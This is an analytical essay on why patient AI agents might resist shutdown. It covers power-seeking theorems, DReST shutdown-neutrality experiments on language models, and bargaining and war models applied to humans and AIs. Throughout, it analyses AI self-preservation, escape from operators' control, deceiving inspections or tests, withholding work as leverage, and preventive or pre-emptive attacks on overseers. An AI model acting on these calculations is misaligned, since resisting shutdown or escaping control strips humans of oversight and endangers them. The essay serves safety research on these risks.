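A better option may be to make shutdown temporary. If operators store an agent unchanged and restart it 100 periods later, it loses about 63% of the value of its future with a discount factor of δ = 0.99, but only about 10% with δ = 0.999. Patience therefore makes an agent more willing to accept a pause, even though it makes permanent deletion worse for the agent. A temporary shutdown would not help when operators want to change the agent's goals, because the restarted agent would no longer pursue the original ones.

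### How many goals favour staying on?

Saklakov's agent gets a reward for every period it runs, so it has an obvious incentive to keep running. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, ask how common such incentives are. They study agents that move between a finite number of states and get a reward in each. They keep the environment's layout fixed, shuffle the rewards among the states, and count how often the best course of action avoids shutdown.

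For example, suppose an agent can shut down or enter a corridor that leads to three rooms, and the five states have different rewards, assigned at random. The agent can stay in any room forever, but it can't stay in the corridor. An agent with δ = 0 looks only one step ahead, so it compares the shutdown state with the corridor and chooses shutdown half the time. A fully patient agent compares the shutdown state with the best of the three rooms and chooses shutdown only a quarter of the time. The patient agent avoids shutdown more often because it cares about where it ends up, and staying on gives it more places to end up.

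Turner and colleagues prove that this holds much more generally when the agent maximises its average reward over an endless run, which corresponds to δ = 1. In the video game Pac-Man, most ways of assigning rewards make it best to avoid the ghosts, even though few of them resemble the game's real scoring. "Most" here means a majority of the ways to shuffle the rewards, a weaker claim than Saklakov's "almost all". The proof doesn't cover discount factors just below 1, for which the researchers only conjecture that the best policies tend to gather resources at the expense of others. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) later extended the approach to agents that don't act optimally, provided that changing their goals can redirect what they do.

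However, developers train agents rather than choosing their goals by shuffling rewards, and training rules out many goals. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider the goals that remain. In the game CoinRun, researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the end of the level. Getting the coin and reaching the end were both goals that fitted the training perfectly. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

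Krakovna and Kramar consider a trained agent that faces a choice about shutdown in a completely new situation. For any goal that fits the agent's training and makes shutdown the best choice, they construct another goal by swapping the reward for shutting down with the reward for a state the agent could keep returning to. The new goal fits the training equally well, because training covered neither state. But under the new goal, staying on is better, because the agent can collect the larger reward repeatedly instead of once.

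The swap works only if repeat visits add up to more than a single visit after discounting. Suppose the agent would first reach the state in period 20 and could return every 10 periods. At δ = 0.9, all those visits together are worth about 0.2 of an immediate visit, so shutdown might still be better. At δ = 0.99, they are worth about 8.6 immediate visits. If the swap works for n states, at least n/(n+1) of the goals that fit the training lead the agent to avoid shutdown, or 90% for nine states. A more patient agent has more of these states, so the share rises with δ.

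### Thorstad's objections

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) accepts the mathematics but doubts that we can learn much from it about real AI systems. He asks whether an agent would resist a shutdown meant to prevent a catastrophe, and he thinks the theorems leave out what distinguishes this case from other shutdowns.

He replies to Thornley's first theorem that a request can change what an agent prefers. A dog that has picked up something disgusting would rather eat it than drop it, until its owner tells it to drop it. An agent might likewise prefer to keep running in general but prefer to stop when asked, because the request is evidence that continuing could be disastrous and because the agent may care about doing what people want. Thornley's theorem covers an agent that nobody has asked to stop.

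The evidence from a shutdown request will influence an agent only if the agent shares some of its operators' concerns. If the hospital agent wants the records arranged in its own way, it learns from the request that the managers disagree, which it may already have known. An agent that wants to comply as an end in itself could accept shutdown whatever its other goals are, but only if that wish is strong enough to outweigh them.

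Patience makes it harder to restrain an agent by giving it a dislike of defying requests. Suppose an agent dislikes defying a request as much as losing 100 periods of reward, and count this dislike as part of C in Saklakov's model. With a 1% shutdown hazard and certain success, an agent with δ = 0.99 complies, because it would give up at most 48.75 periods of reward to be safe. An agent with δ = 0.999 would give up 908, so it confronts its operators despite having the same dislike. The dislike would restrain patient agents better if it recurred. An agent that disliked every period outside human control as much as it valued running would gain nothing from winning at any δ.

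Thornley also doubts that developers could confirm they had trained an agent to have a broad enough aversion to resisting shutdown. They can punish it for blocking the shutdown button, but it could instead mislead them, make threats, build a decoy button or copy itself elsewhere. Even if they trained against each of these tricks, the agent might learn to avoid only those. A patient agent would put more effort into finding one they had missed.

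Thorstad answers that this assumes too much hostility to begin with. An agent may often fail to do what people want and still stop when they urgently warn it of a catastrophe, just as a disobedient dog doesn't eat its owner. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* similarly allows that it may not be that hard to train an AI not to seek power if developers actively try to, which evolution did not do when it shaped humans. Both points are compatible with Thornley's third theorem, and they give reasons to think that developers might produce agents that would have to give up too much to resist shutdown.

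Thorstad objects to Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that an agent is equally likely to learn any goal that fits its training. Someone who has learned not to steal will not steal an unattended albino snake just because they have never seen one. Modern AI systems also apply what they learn from familiar cases to new ones, so an agent that has learned to honour shutdown requests will probably honour an unfamiliar one.

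This objection seems right, and it greatly weakens the 90% figure. Suppose nine goals avoid shutdown for each one that accepts it, but training makes the accepting goal 100 times as likely as each of the others. Then the chance that the agent avoids shutdown is 9/109, or about 8%. The theorem doesn't cover how strongly training favours one goal over another. Generalisation doesn't always help either, since the CoinRun agent generalised from the wrong lesson.

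So these results are poor predictors of whether a given AI will resist shutdown. They are more informative about how resistance would change with patience in an agent that lacks a strong enough reason to comply. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that results of this kind are more likely to predict behaviour when agents have a chance of absolute or near-absolute power. Similarly, in the calculations above, confrontation is attractive when the agent has a high chance of winning and would have lasting safety afterwards.

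### Making agents short-sighted

The simplest way to reduce a patient agent's resistance to shutdown is to make it impatient. Thornley suggests training it with a reward that shrinks over time, so that it earns more for discovering a fact today than for discovering the same fact tomorrow.

Saklakov's threshold limits how long the agent's effective horizon could be before it would gain by confronting humans. If the agent lost no reward by confronting them, the limit would be 1 + 1/√h periods, which is 11 periods when the hazard h is 1%. If it lost 20 periods of reward, the limit would rise to about 58. Security that makes the agent lose more reward by tampering therefore allows developers to use more patient agents. But an agent with a horizon beyond the limit would be worth more to its users, so developers would have a reason to exceed it.

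Another option is to give the agent a goal that ends with its task. Even an agent that doesn't discount future reward then has little to gain from surviving past the deadline. If the risk of shutdown is 1% per period, a task shorter than about 15 periods gives the agent no reason to confront its operators, even if doing so carried no penalty. But if the task lasts 100 periods, the agent would give up as much as about 36 periods of reward to be safe from shutdown until the end. A deadline therefore works well for short tasks, such as an afternoon of coding, but much less well for long ones, such as running a business for a year.

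Training an agent on short tasks also does not guarantee that it will learn a short-term goal. In training, a goal that ends with the task may produce the same behaviour as one that continues beyond it. The difference might appear only when the agent gets a chance to affect what happens after the task.

In a 2024 article in *Science*, Michael Cohen and co-authors, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, went further and proposed that governments forbid developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. They define these as systems designed to prefer plans that better serve a goal over a long time horizon. They argued that such an agent would have an incentive to take control of its own rewards and stop humans from withholding them. Testing might not reveal the danger, because a capable agent could recognize the test and behave well until it ended.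 They also called for strict controls on the resources needed to build these agents.

The proposal rightly covers how far ahead an agent plans and what it plans for, not just how long a task it can finish. But this would make it hard to enforce, because regulators can measure whether an agent completes a month's work much more easily than they can measure its goals for next year. A ban would also rule out many of the agents that companies most want, including ones that would have complied. Companies could still use short-sighted agents for each stage of a long project and have people do the long-term planning, but this would be slower.

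### Agents that don't mind how long they run

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes a way to remove a patient agent's incentive to avoid shutdown without making it less patient. POST stands for Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, where a trajectory is a complete run of the agent. A POST agent prefers more facts to fewer when two runs have the same length, but it has no preference between runs of different lengths.

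An agent has what philosophers call a preferential gap when it neither prefers one of two outcomes nor is exactly indifferent between them. This violates completeness, the assumption that one or the other must be true. Someone who is exactly indifferent between two jobs will take the first if its pay rises by £1. But many people who can't choose between being a teacher and being a musician still can't choose when the teaching job's pay rises by £1.

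In the earlier example, a patient POST agent still prefers ⟨40, 70⟩ to ⟨50, 50⟩, because both runs have the same length. But it has no preference between either of these and ⟨50, shutdown⟩, which is shorter, so it no longer has the chain of preferences that made it give up 10 facts to prevent shutdown. The agent can be as patient as its job requires within a run of any given length without being willing to give anything up to make the run longer.

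Thornley proves that POST, together with some other conditions, implies Neutrality+, which means that the agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely it is to have a run of each length. It therefore won't spend resources on making a longer run more likely.

Researchers train such agents with a method called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST), which lowers an agent's reward when it keeps choosing runs of the same length. The agent does best by varying the length at random and collecting as much as it can in each run. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* with simple agents that collect coins on a grid and can press a button to delay shutdown. The agents learned both to vary the length of their runs and to collect coins effectively.

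Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the tests to more complex agents and to language models. They score neutrality by how evenly an agent spreads its choices over the possible lengths:

Neutrality = −Σ P(length) × log₂ P(length)

With two possible lengths, an agent gets the highest score, 1, by choosing each half the time. Usefulness is scored by comparing the coins the agent collects with the most it could have collected in a run of that length, and averaging over the lengths it chooses.

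On grids not seen in training, DReST agents scored 11% or 18% higher on usefulness than ordinarily trained agents, depending on the learning algorithm. Cullen and colleagues also tested whether language models would pay to influence when they shut down. DReST training cut the average probability of paying from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. Paying was the most likely choice on more than half of the prompts before the training and on 1% or fewer afterwards.

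*Towards shutdownable agents*, another version of the study, posted on LessWrong, covers four language models and reports smaller effects. DReST models chose answers that influenced shutdown 5 to 20 percentage points less often than models trained on a conventional reward, and 17 to 27 points less often in a follow-up test where influencing shutdown gained them little. The reduction is encouraging, especially since the models had not trained on this kind of choice. But a model that still gives something up to influence its shutdown almost a third of the time is far from neutral, and staying neutral through months of real work is much harder than choosing an answer in a test.

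Thorstad objects that DReST makes agents less useful than its scores suggest. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short run, or press the button and collect 10 in a long one. An ordinary agent takes the long run and gets 10. A perfectly neutral agent chooses each half the time and averages 5.5. Yet both get the maximum usefulness score, because each collects all the coins it can in the run it chooses. If the long run offered 1,000 coins instead, the neutral agent would average 500.5, losing almost half of what the ordinary agent gets. Thorstad thinks developers should establish how serious the danger is before accepting such losses.

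Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from the ordinary meaning of usefulness. How much this matters depends on who should decide how long an agent runs. If the operators decide, the agent needs to do good work for as long as they let it run, and they can extend a run that is going well, so the neutral agent may lose very little. But it would be a poor choice for a job that requires it to keep itself running, such as operating a space probe that is out of contact with Earth for weeks.

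POST also deals with only part of the conflict over control. An agent that doesn't care how long it runs would have no reason to resist being shut down, but it could still have a reason to steal money or computing power, because these would help it in a run of any length.

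## Bargains that cannot be kept when power is shifting

In the calculations so far, an agent either accepted what its operators gave it or fought them. They could also negotiate, as Barnett expects, because a fight would harm both sides. But countries in the same position have often gone to war anyway. Political scientists have identified several reasons, and one of the most important gets stronger as the parties become more patient.

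### Why some bargain beats war

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argued that most accounts of why wars happen don't explain why the two sides failed to settle instead. War uses up lives, money and equipment, so however it ends, both sides would have done better to agree on the same outcome in advance and keep what they spent on fighting. This is true even if the winner gains far more than it spends. A good explanation therefore has to show what stopped the two sides from finding a bargain that both preferred, not just that one side expected to profit from a war.

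Suppose a government and a group of AI agents both want control of a network of data centres. The government has a 70% chance of winning a war, and a war would do each side damage equal to 10% of the network's value. The government can expect 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 of the network's value from fighting, and the AIs can expect 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. Any division that gives the government between 60% and 80% is better for both than war. The width of this bargaining range is the sum of the damage to the two sides. If the government's chance of winning were 95%, the range would be between 85% and 100%, so some bargains would still be better for both than war.

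Fearon identified three reasons rational parties might fail to reach such a bargain. They may have private information about their strength or determination and a reason to lie about it. They may face a commitment problem, in which one side would later have reason to break the bargain and can't bind itself to keep it. Or the stakes may be impossible to divide, though Fearon found this less convincing because the parties can usually add something else to the deal.

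### Hidden strength

Private information can cause a war even when both sides would rather avoid one. Suppose the government doesn't know whether the AIs' chance of winning is 30% or 60%. Weak AIs would accept 20% of the network, but strong ones would fight if offered less than 50%. If the government offers 50%, it keeps half for certain. If it offers 20%, it keeps 80% when the AIs are weak. When they are strong, they fight, and the government gets only 30% on average (its 40% chance of winning minus the equivalent of 10% of the network that it loses by fighting). The low offer is better for the government unless it thinks the AIs are at least 60% likely to be strong. The AIs can't solve this by announcing that they are strong, since weak AIs would make the same announcement.

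Patience can make this gamble more attractive. Suppose the two sides divide the network's output in every period, and war makes each side lose one period's output, once. That loss is equivalent to losing 10% of the output forever for a side with δ = 0.9, as in the example, but only 1% for a side with δ = 0.99. If both sides are that patient, the government does better with the low offer unless it is about 94% sure that the AIs are strong.

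But hidden information explains some wars poorly. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) points out that 70 of the 123 civil wars that started between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years, by which time the fighters usually knew each other's strength quite well. He also argues that Britain went to war with Germany in 1939 after becoming more certain about what Hitler wanted and realizing it would rather fight than satisfy him. If better information can make war more likely, something else must be stopping the two sides from reaching a bargain.

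### When one side is losing ground

A declining side may launch a preventive attack because it expects its rival to abandon today's bargain once the rival is stronger. Let q be the declining side's chance of winning if it attacks now, and suppose this chance falls by d next period and then stays the same. The stake is worth 1 per period. A war permanently decides who gets the stake and lowers each side's payoff by c in every period from then on.

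If the declining side attacks now, it expects q − c per period, which is worth (q−c)/(1−δ). If it waits, the most that the rising side can give it this period is the whole stake, 1. From next period on, the rising side has to give it only q − d − c per period, because that is all it could then expect from fighting. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + δ(q−d−c)/(1−δ). The declining side attacks when

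(q−c)/(1−δ) > 1 + δ(q−d−c)/(1−δ)

which simplifies to

d > (1−δ)(1−q+c)/δ

The table uses q = 0.7 and c = 0.1. The middle columns show what the declining side gets if its chance of winning is about to fall from 0.7 to 0.4.

| δ | Value of attacking now | Most it can get by waiting | Attacks if d exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 6 | 3.7 | 0.044 |
| 0.99 | 60 | 30.7 | 0.004 |

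At δ = 0.5, the rising side can prevent a war by handing over nearly everything for one period. At δ = 0.9 it can't, because one period's concessions are too small to make up for all the later periods in which the declining side will get less. At δ = 0.99, the declining side attacks to prevent a drop of less than half a percentage point in its chance of winning.

Both sides could still gain from a promise that the rising side had to keep. At δ = 0.9, a promise of 0.65 of the stake in every period would be worth 6.5 to the declining side, more than the 6 it expects from war. The rising side would keep 3.5, more than the 2 it expects from war. But after one period, the declining side would accept 0.3 of the stake, so the rising side would have reason to cut the share it gives by more than half. The declining side foresees this and attacks while its chances are still good.

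These figures depend on the assumptions that both sides know the odds, the rising side makes the offers, a war is decisive, and nobody can hand over more than the whole stake in one period. If the declining side could collect several years' concessions in advance, it would have less reason to fight. But these would have to be concessions the rising side couldn't take back later, which rules out most of what an AI and a government would be likely to offer each other.

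Tingley sets out Fearon's own condition for a preventive attack, which treats the cost of war as a one-off loss, C. That loss is equivalent to a cost of c = (1−δ)C in every period, and substituting this value for c makes the two conditions identical. Patience has an even larger effect when the cost is one-off, because a patient side spreads the loss over more periods.

In Powell's basic model of war, the cost is instead the share of the stake that fighting destroys, so the losing side bears none of it. If war destroys a seventh of the stake for good, attacking with q = 0.7 is again worth 0.6 per period. The thresholds in the last column of the table then become 0.47, 0.052 and 0.0047. These are slightly higher, but they fall just as steeply as patience increases.

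Powell concludes that large, rapid shifts of power lead to war, and the formula gives the same result because it applies to the fall in a single period. Suppose the same drop from 0.7 to 0.4 takes ten periods, at 0.03 per period. A declining side with δ = 0.9 then never has reason to attack, because each step is below its threshold of 0.044, which rises as q falls. But a side with δ = 0.99 attacks at once. So the more patient the declining side is, the slower a shift can be and still lead to war. If the periods are years, a decline over decades can be fast enough to make a very patient agent attack.

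### Whose patience matters

The discount factor in this condition is the declining side's. Patience on the rising side helps keep the peace, because a patient rising side will give up nearly everything now for a stronger position later. But it can't give up more than everything, and its patience doesn't make its later promises believable.

Humans might be the declining side if AI systems are becoming more capable. A preventive attack would then mean shutting AIs down, or destroying the computers they run on, before they become too strong to stop. The AIs' patience would give them a reason to wait and make generous concessions, as the optimist expects. But patient humans would know that the concessions might end once the AIs no longer needed to make them.

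Human leaders may not be that patient, though. Tingley quotes the political scientists Norrin Ripsman and Jack Levy, who argue that leaders of democracies usually have short time horizons and so have less reason to use force against a distant threat. Their impatience would make a preventive attack on AI less likely, but it could also let AIs become strong enough to take control later.

If oversight is improving, the AI might instead be the declining side. Suppose it has a 30% chance of escaping its operators' control today, but new monitoring will cut this to 25% next period. With c = 0.1, its threshold is about 0.089 at δ = 0.9 and 0.008 at δ = 0.99. The drop of 0.05 would therefore provoke the more patient agent, but the less patient one would still cooperate if the operators offered it enough.

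These thresholds probably overstate how easy it is to keep the peace, because they assume the operators would hand over the entire stake for one period if they had to. If they would never give the AI more than 30% of the stake, the threshold at δ = 0.9 drops to 0.011, and the less patient agent attacks too. Humans would almost certainly refuse to hand over everything they have for even a short time, and they probably couldn't take it back afterwards.

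An individual AI can also lose power while AI in general gains it. When a developer retires a model and trains a stronger one, humans become weaker relative to AI, but the old model also loses its chance to act. If the new model has different goals, both the humans and the old model may expect their positions to worsen. Each would then have a motive for a preventive attack, although they would probably see different opponents as the threat.

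A rising side should prefer to wait, but sometimes it goes to war anyway. In *An Economic Theory of War*, Monteiro and Debs (2018) note that Fearon's and Powell's models predict that rising states won't go to war, because peace lets them keep getting stronger. Yet Monteiro and Debs count Germany and Japan in the Second World War among the weak, rising states that did. An AI that is getting stronger therefore has a good reason to keep the peace for now, but it may not be a decisive one.

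### The cost of an armed peace

Patient parties may also fight because peace is expensive. Two sides that don't trust each other have to keep paying for protection, and Powell points out that a state may prefer war if deterring an enemy forever would cost more than trying to get rid of it. The economists Michelle Garfinkel and Stergios Skaperdas made a similar argument in 2000, using a model with a fixed number of periods. *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2009) developed and tested a version with no known end.

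In the version tested, two sides compete for a prize of 100 in each period, and each has to spend 30 on arms. If they share the prize equally, each nets 50 − 30 = 20 per period. If either side chooses to fight, the war destroys 30 of that period's prize, and each side has an even chance of winning. The winner takes the full 100 in every later period and no longer needs arms, while the loser gets nothing.

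Fighting is worth 5 on average in the first period, 15 less than sharing, but an average of 50 in every later period, 30 more than sharing. War is therefore better if 30δ/(1−δ) exceeds 15, that is, when δ is above 1/3. The gain comes entirely from no longer having to pay for arms, since neither side expects to win more than half the time.

If each side spends an amount a on arms per period, the threshold is 15/(15+a). It would be 0.75 if each side spent only 5, and about 0.94 if each spent only 1. If peace required no arms, neither side would gain by fighting, however patient it was. So even a small amount of permanent arms spending can make war attractive to sides that are patient enough.

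McBride and Skaperdas also show that patience can increase spending on arms. When each side chooses how much to spend, a longer future makes winning more valuable, so both must spend more to improve their odds, even if they never fight. If a war would destroy half of one period's prize, raising δ from 0.9 to 0.95 more than doubles what they spend.

Humans who live alongside AIs they don't trust would have similar costs. They would have to pay for monitoring, security tests and backup systems, and they would get less work out of the AIs they restricted. An AI with different goals would lose time and freedom to the same restrictions. A decisive victory could end these losses for the AI, but it would help humans less, because they would have to start monitoring again as soon as they built another AI. The model assumes that the winner never faces another opponent, which is more plausible for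 an AI that has taken over the world than for a company that has deleted one bad AI.

A settlement could remove this reason to fight if it made peace less burdensome. For example, better tools for checking what an AI is trying to do would let operators spend less on watching it and restrict it less, and would make a promise easier to check. But the tools could also shift power towards humans, and if they did so quickly, a patient AI might attack before the tools were ready.

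### Experiments on costly fights

McBride and Skaperdas tested their model on 72 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, using the numbers above. The instructions didn't mention war. Each student chose between "split", which shared the points, and "flip", which let a simulated coin toss decide who got them. If either partner chose to flip, both had to accept the result. Students made one choice per partner, which applied for as long as the pairing lasted.

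The chance that a pairing would continue after each round was 0, ½ or ¾. The students chose to flip 27% of the time when there was no chance of another round, 63% when the chance was ½ and 66% when it was ¾. Since one flip was enough to start a fight, 51%, 13% and 8% of pairings, respectively, stayed peaceful. Dal Bó had used the same three chances in his prisoner's dilemma experiments, where a longer future made people more cooperative. So a longer future can make people either more or less peaceful, depending on how a fight would affect their future dealings.

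Most of the students responded to the incentive, but flipping was worth more on average when the chance of continuing was ½ or ¾. They had no agreement to negotiate and no one whose promises they might doubt. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that people will gamble for a lasting advantage than that bargaining would have failed.

Tingley's experiment tested the commitment problem more directly. In each pair, one player proposed how to divide a resource worth 1 per round. The other could accept or choose a lottery, which cost each player 0.2 once and gave the winner the whole resource in every later round. The proposer had a 30% chance of winning the lottery in the first round and a 70% chance from the second round on. The chance of another round was 30% for one group of 36 students and 70% for another group of 36.

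The player receiving the offers was the declining side, with q = 0.7 and d = 0.4. By the formula above, when the chance of another round is 0.7, that player should choose the lottery if d is more than about 0.15. When the chance is 0.3, no possible value of d is large enough. In theory, then, every first offer should fail when the chance of another round is 0.7, while a good enough offer should succeed when it is 0.3.

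The difference was much smaller than that. Each student faced every other member of their session once, then repeated the process. In the first run, students rejected 54% of first-round offers when the chance of continuing was 0.7 and 55% when it was 0.3. In the second run, the figures were 63% and 51%, a difference that could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.08). The effect was clearer for generous offers of at least 0.7. Students in the second run rejected 61% of these when another round was likely and 35% when it was unlikely.

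Many fights in the group with the shorter future seem to have happened because the offers were too low. Under the theory, proposers in that group should offer 0.73, but in the second run they offered only 0.63 on average. The experiment therefore gives the theory modest support, mostly from players with some practice. Like most of the prisoner's dilemma experiments, both of these studies varied the chance of future rounds rather than how much people valued them. Repeating them with delayed payments, as Kim did for cooperation, would be useful.

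### Patience as bargaining power

Even when power isn't shifting, patience affects how much each side gets from a bargain. In a model that the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, two players take turns proposing how to divide something worth 1, and each rejected offer delays agreement by one period. A player that doesn't mind waiting for its turn to propose loses little by rejecting a bad offer.

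Let x be the share that the first player gets when it proposes, and y the share that the second player gets when it proposes. The second player will accept an offer if it is worth at least as much as waiting one period to get y. The first player therefore offers exactly δ₂y, which means that x = 1 − δ₂y. By the same reasoning, y = 1 − δ₁x. Solving the two equations gives

x = (1−δ₂)/(1−δ₁δ₂)

A proposer with δ = 0.99 facing a player with δ = 0.9 gets about 0.917. The more patient player does well even when the other goes first, because it can refuse anything less than about 0.908. If both have δ = 0.99, the proposer gets only about 0.503.

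This partly supports the optimist, because the players know each other's patience and so reach agreement immediately and waste nothing. A patient AI could get most of what it wanted by being willing to wait, without force. But the terms might be bad for humans, who would get about 8% in this example. If humans could expect 20% from a war, as the AIs could in the data centre example, they would do better to fight than to accept 8%, so the AI would have to offer them at least 20%.

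In practice, neither side knows how long the other can hold out. Fearon argued in 1998 that patience has opposite effects on international agreements. A long future makes an agreement easier to enforce, since each side has more to lose by breaking it. But it also makes the terms more important, because the parties must live with them for longer. In a passage that Tingley quotes, Fearon predicts that costly standoffs are more likely when leaders discount future payoffs relatively little.

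Suppose two sides get nothing until one gives in and accepts 40% of the stake, leaving 60% for the other. A side that gives in now gets 0.4 in every period. If it holds out for n periods and then wins, it gets 0.6 in every period after that, so waiting is worthwhile if δ^n is more than 2/3. It should be willing to wait up to 3 periods at δ = 0.9 and up to 40 at δ = 0.99. Two very patient sides could therefore waste a lot of time before cooperating, each hoping that the other was about to give in.

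A standoff of this kind needn't be violent. An AI might refuse to do useful work until it got more freedom, while its operators refused to run it until it complied. Both sides would still lose something, and the standoff could give other companies or countries time to build a rival AI. A rival would change the balance of power and give one of the original parties a reason to stop waiting.

### Would AI and humanity go to war?

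In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Simon Goldstein applies these ideas to AIs that have goals in conflict with ours, can reason strategically and are roughly as powerful as humans. He excludes vastly stronger AIs because they would lose so little in a war that they would have hardly any reason to bargain. The AIs might act as many copies of one system, as a group of companies or as rebels within a human state, so they wouldn't necessarily need their own government.

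He argues that humans and AIs would be unusually likely to disagree about who would win a war. Test scores don't translate into a chance of victory, and there has been no earlier war between humans and AIs to learn from. Some human weapons, such as biological ones, might have no effect on AIs. AIs also make plans that their developers can't easily read, and they may behave differently in unfamiliar situations.

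Uncertainty alone doesn't cause war, since both sides could be equally unsure and still agree on the odds. Goldstein replies that humans and AIs may analyse the same evidence in very different ways. Many people might also dismiss AIs as obedient tools and assume that humans are certain to win. Suppose each side would lose the equivalent of 0.1 of the stake by fighting. If humans think they have an 80% chance of winning, they will demand at least 0.7. If the AIs think they have a 50% chance, they will demand at least 0.4. The demands add up to 1.1, so no division can satisfy both. If humans lowered their estimate to 65%, a bargain would be possible.

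Goldstein's argument about power shifts depends on how quickly AI is improving. Developers can make models more capable by using more data and computing power, and some abilities appear suddenly as models get larger. AIs may also begin to improve other AIs, which could make progress much faster. He compares this with 1981, when Israel attacked an Iraqi nuclear reactor to stop Iraq from developing weapons that would have changed the balance of power.

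Some bargains would themselves shift power. An AI that accepts an off switch becomes weaker and less able to insist on the rest of the deal. Humans become weaker in the same way if they let an AI improve itself. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on either issue, because even a limited right to improve still shifts some power. This seems too pessimistic. According to the formula above, the two sides can manage a small enough shift by compensating whichever side is losing power. For example, an AI could accept a series of small improvements in oversight and receive some benefit in return for each. But the steps would have to be very small if the AI were very patient.

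Goldstein also worries that a war would be hard to limit once it started. People at war have often spared civilians or stopped at a river or border because both sides could recognise these as natural limits, which the economist Thomas Schelling called focal points. AIs may have no civilians, cities or territory for humans to spare in return, and their data centres may be inside human cities.

He illustrates this with a game in which each side chooses limited or total war. If both choose limited war, each gets 0.4, and if both choose total war, each gets 0.1. If only one chooses total war, it gets 0.3 and the other gets nothing. With these payoffs, a side should show restraint only if it thinks the other side is more likely than not to do the same. Without a history of restraint or any obvious place to stop, both sides may lack that confidence.

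This explains why a war would be terrible better than it explains why one would begin. If both sides expect any war to be total, they expect to lose more from it, which gives them more reason to settle. In the data centre example, raising each side's expected losses from war from 10% to 20% would widen the bargaining range from 20% of the network to 40%. Missing focal points might still help to start a war if one side thought it could safely use a little force and misjudged how much the other would tolerate.

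Goldstein's main remedies follow from these causes:

- To reduce disagreement about the odds, developers could measure AIs' abilities better, study how they reason and run war games that include them.
- To slow power shifts, governments could limit how fast AIs improve and prevent AIs from improving other AIs.
- To create natural limits on war, people could give AIs physical bodies or a territory of their own, perhaps in Antarctica.

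He also suggests giving AIs property rights, so that they would have more to gain from trade, and a place in democratic politics, since democracies rarely fight each other.

Some of these remedies could work against one another. Property and territory would make peace more valuable to AIs but also give them resources to use in a later conflict. If humans expected this to make AIs much stronger, they would have a new reason for a preventive attack. Limits on AIs' abilities would avoid that danger by keeping the balance of power steady, but if oversight kept improving, the AIs would become the declining side. The safest approach would be to change oversight and AIs' abilities slowly enough that neither side had reason to fear becoming much weaker in the next few years.

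Another difficulty for Goldstein's argument is that humans have not already shut AI down. If power is shifting towards AI, humans should have the strongest motive for a preventive attack while it is still easy. A side with δ = 0.9, a 99% chance of winning and a lasting cost of only 1% of the stake should attack to prevent that chance from falling by about 0.2 percentage points.

But stopping AI would also mean giving up its benefits. If this loss came to half of the stake, on top of the 1% lost to war, the threshold would rise to about 5.8 percentage points. Many people also doubt that AIs will ever have goals worth fighting over, and a country that stopped alone might fall behind its rivals. The present peace could therefore end if the benefits of AI fell or people began to take the threat more seriously, so it is weak evidence about whether humans and AIs could keep a bargain.

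Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) argue that the commitment problem explains why wars start, but not how fighting solves the problem so that the two sides can make peace. This is a serious weakness when the sides are countries, since most countries survive their wars and go back to bargaining. This weakness may matter less for a conflict over control of AI, which could end with one side permanently unable to fight.

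### Whether AIs could bind themselves

If two parties could make promises that neither was able to break, a power shift would give them no reason to fight. *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Jesse Clifton, Samuel Martin and Anthony DiGiovanni, 2022) considers the possibility that advanced AIs would be better than humans at making such commitments. An AI might let others inspect its code, for example, or build a successor that both sides had designed to carry out the agreement. Such methods could also help with private information, because an AI could prove how strong it was.

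Two AIs could probably use these methods more easily than an AI and a human could. Showing someone a model's weights proves little if they can't use them to predict what the model will do. An AI that had learned to deceive its operators could also agree to an inspection because it knew what the inspection would miss. Humans might have to rely on other AIs to check the promise, and would need some reason to trust those AIs.

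The ability to make binding commitments can cause conflict too. If each side binds itself to demand 70% of the stake before it learns what the other has done, they can no longer reach the agreement both would have preferred. A side may also rush to commit first to force the other to give way. Binding promises therefore help only if the parties can negotiate before making them or leave room to adjust.

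How much this would reduce the danger from shifting power depends on which side is getting stronger. If AIs are, they have to promise not to exploit their future strength, and better methods of commitment could make that promise believable. If better oversight is making humans stronger, humans have to make the promise, which would be harder for them. A patient AI that was promised a share of computing power for thirty years would care whether every government in that period kept the promise, but the government making it would have to bind perhaps six or seven later governments, any of which could change the law.

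## Striking first out of fear of being struck

Even if power isn't shifting, two sides may go to war because each fears the other will attack first. This can happen when whoever starts the war is much more likely to win it.

An attack made out of fear of an imminent attack is pre-emptive. Operators act pre-emptively if they shut down an AI because they think it will disable their safeguards tonight. If they shut it down because they doubt they could control next year's version, the attack is preventive. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024) points out that pre-emption makes sense only if striking first brings an advantage. Otherwise, a frightened side could wait and defend itself just as well.

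The usual example is the First World War. On one account, each power rushed to mobilise in 1914 because it feared that waiting would let its enemy strike a decisive blow. But the historian Fritz Fischer argued that Germany wanted to expand, and it is still hard to tell how much the powers acted from fear and how much from ambition. Powell applies his explanation of preventive war to pre-emption too, because a side that lets its enemy strike first may lose as much power in an hour as a declining side loses over years.

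### Reciprocal fear

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational sides could end up at war purely because of what each expected the other to do. A small chance of attack might grow through a "multiplier" effect as each side responds to the other's fear. Suppose a company thinks its AI might try to escape. The AI knows this and expects the company to consider shutting it down early, which gives it more reason to escape before that happens. The company can work this out too, so it has more reason to shut the AI down even sooner.

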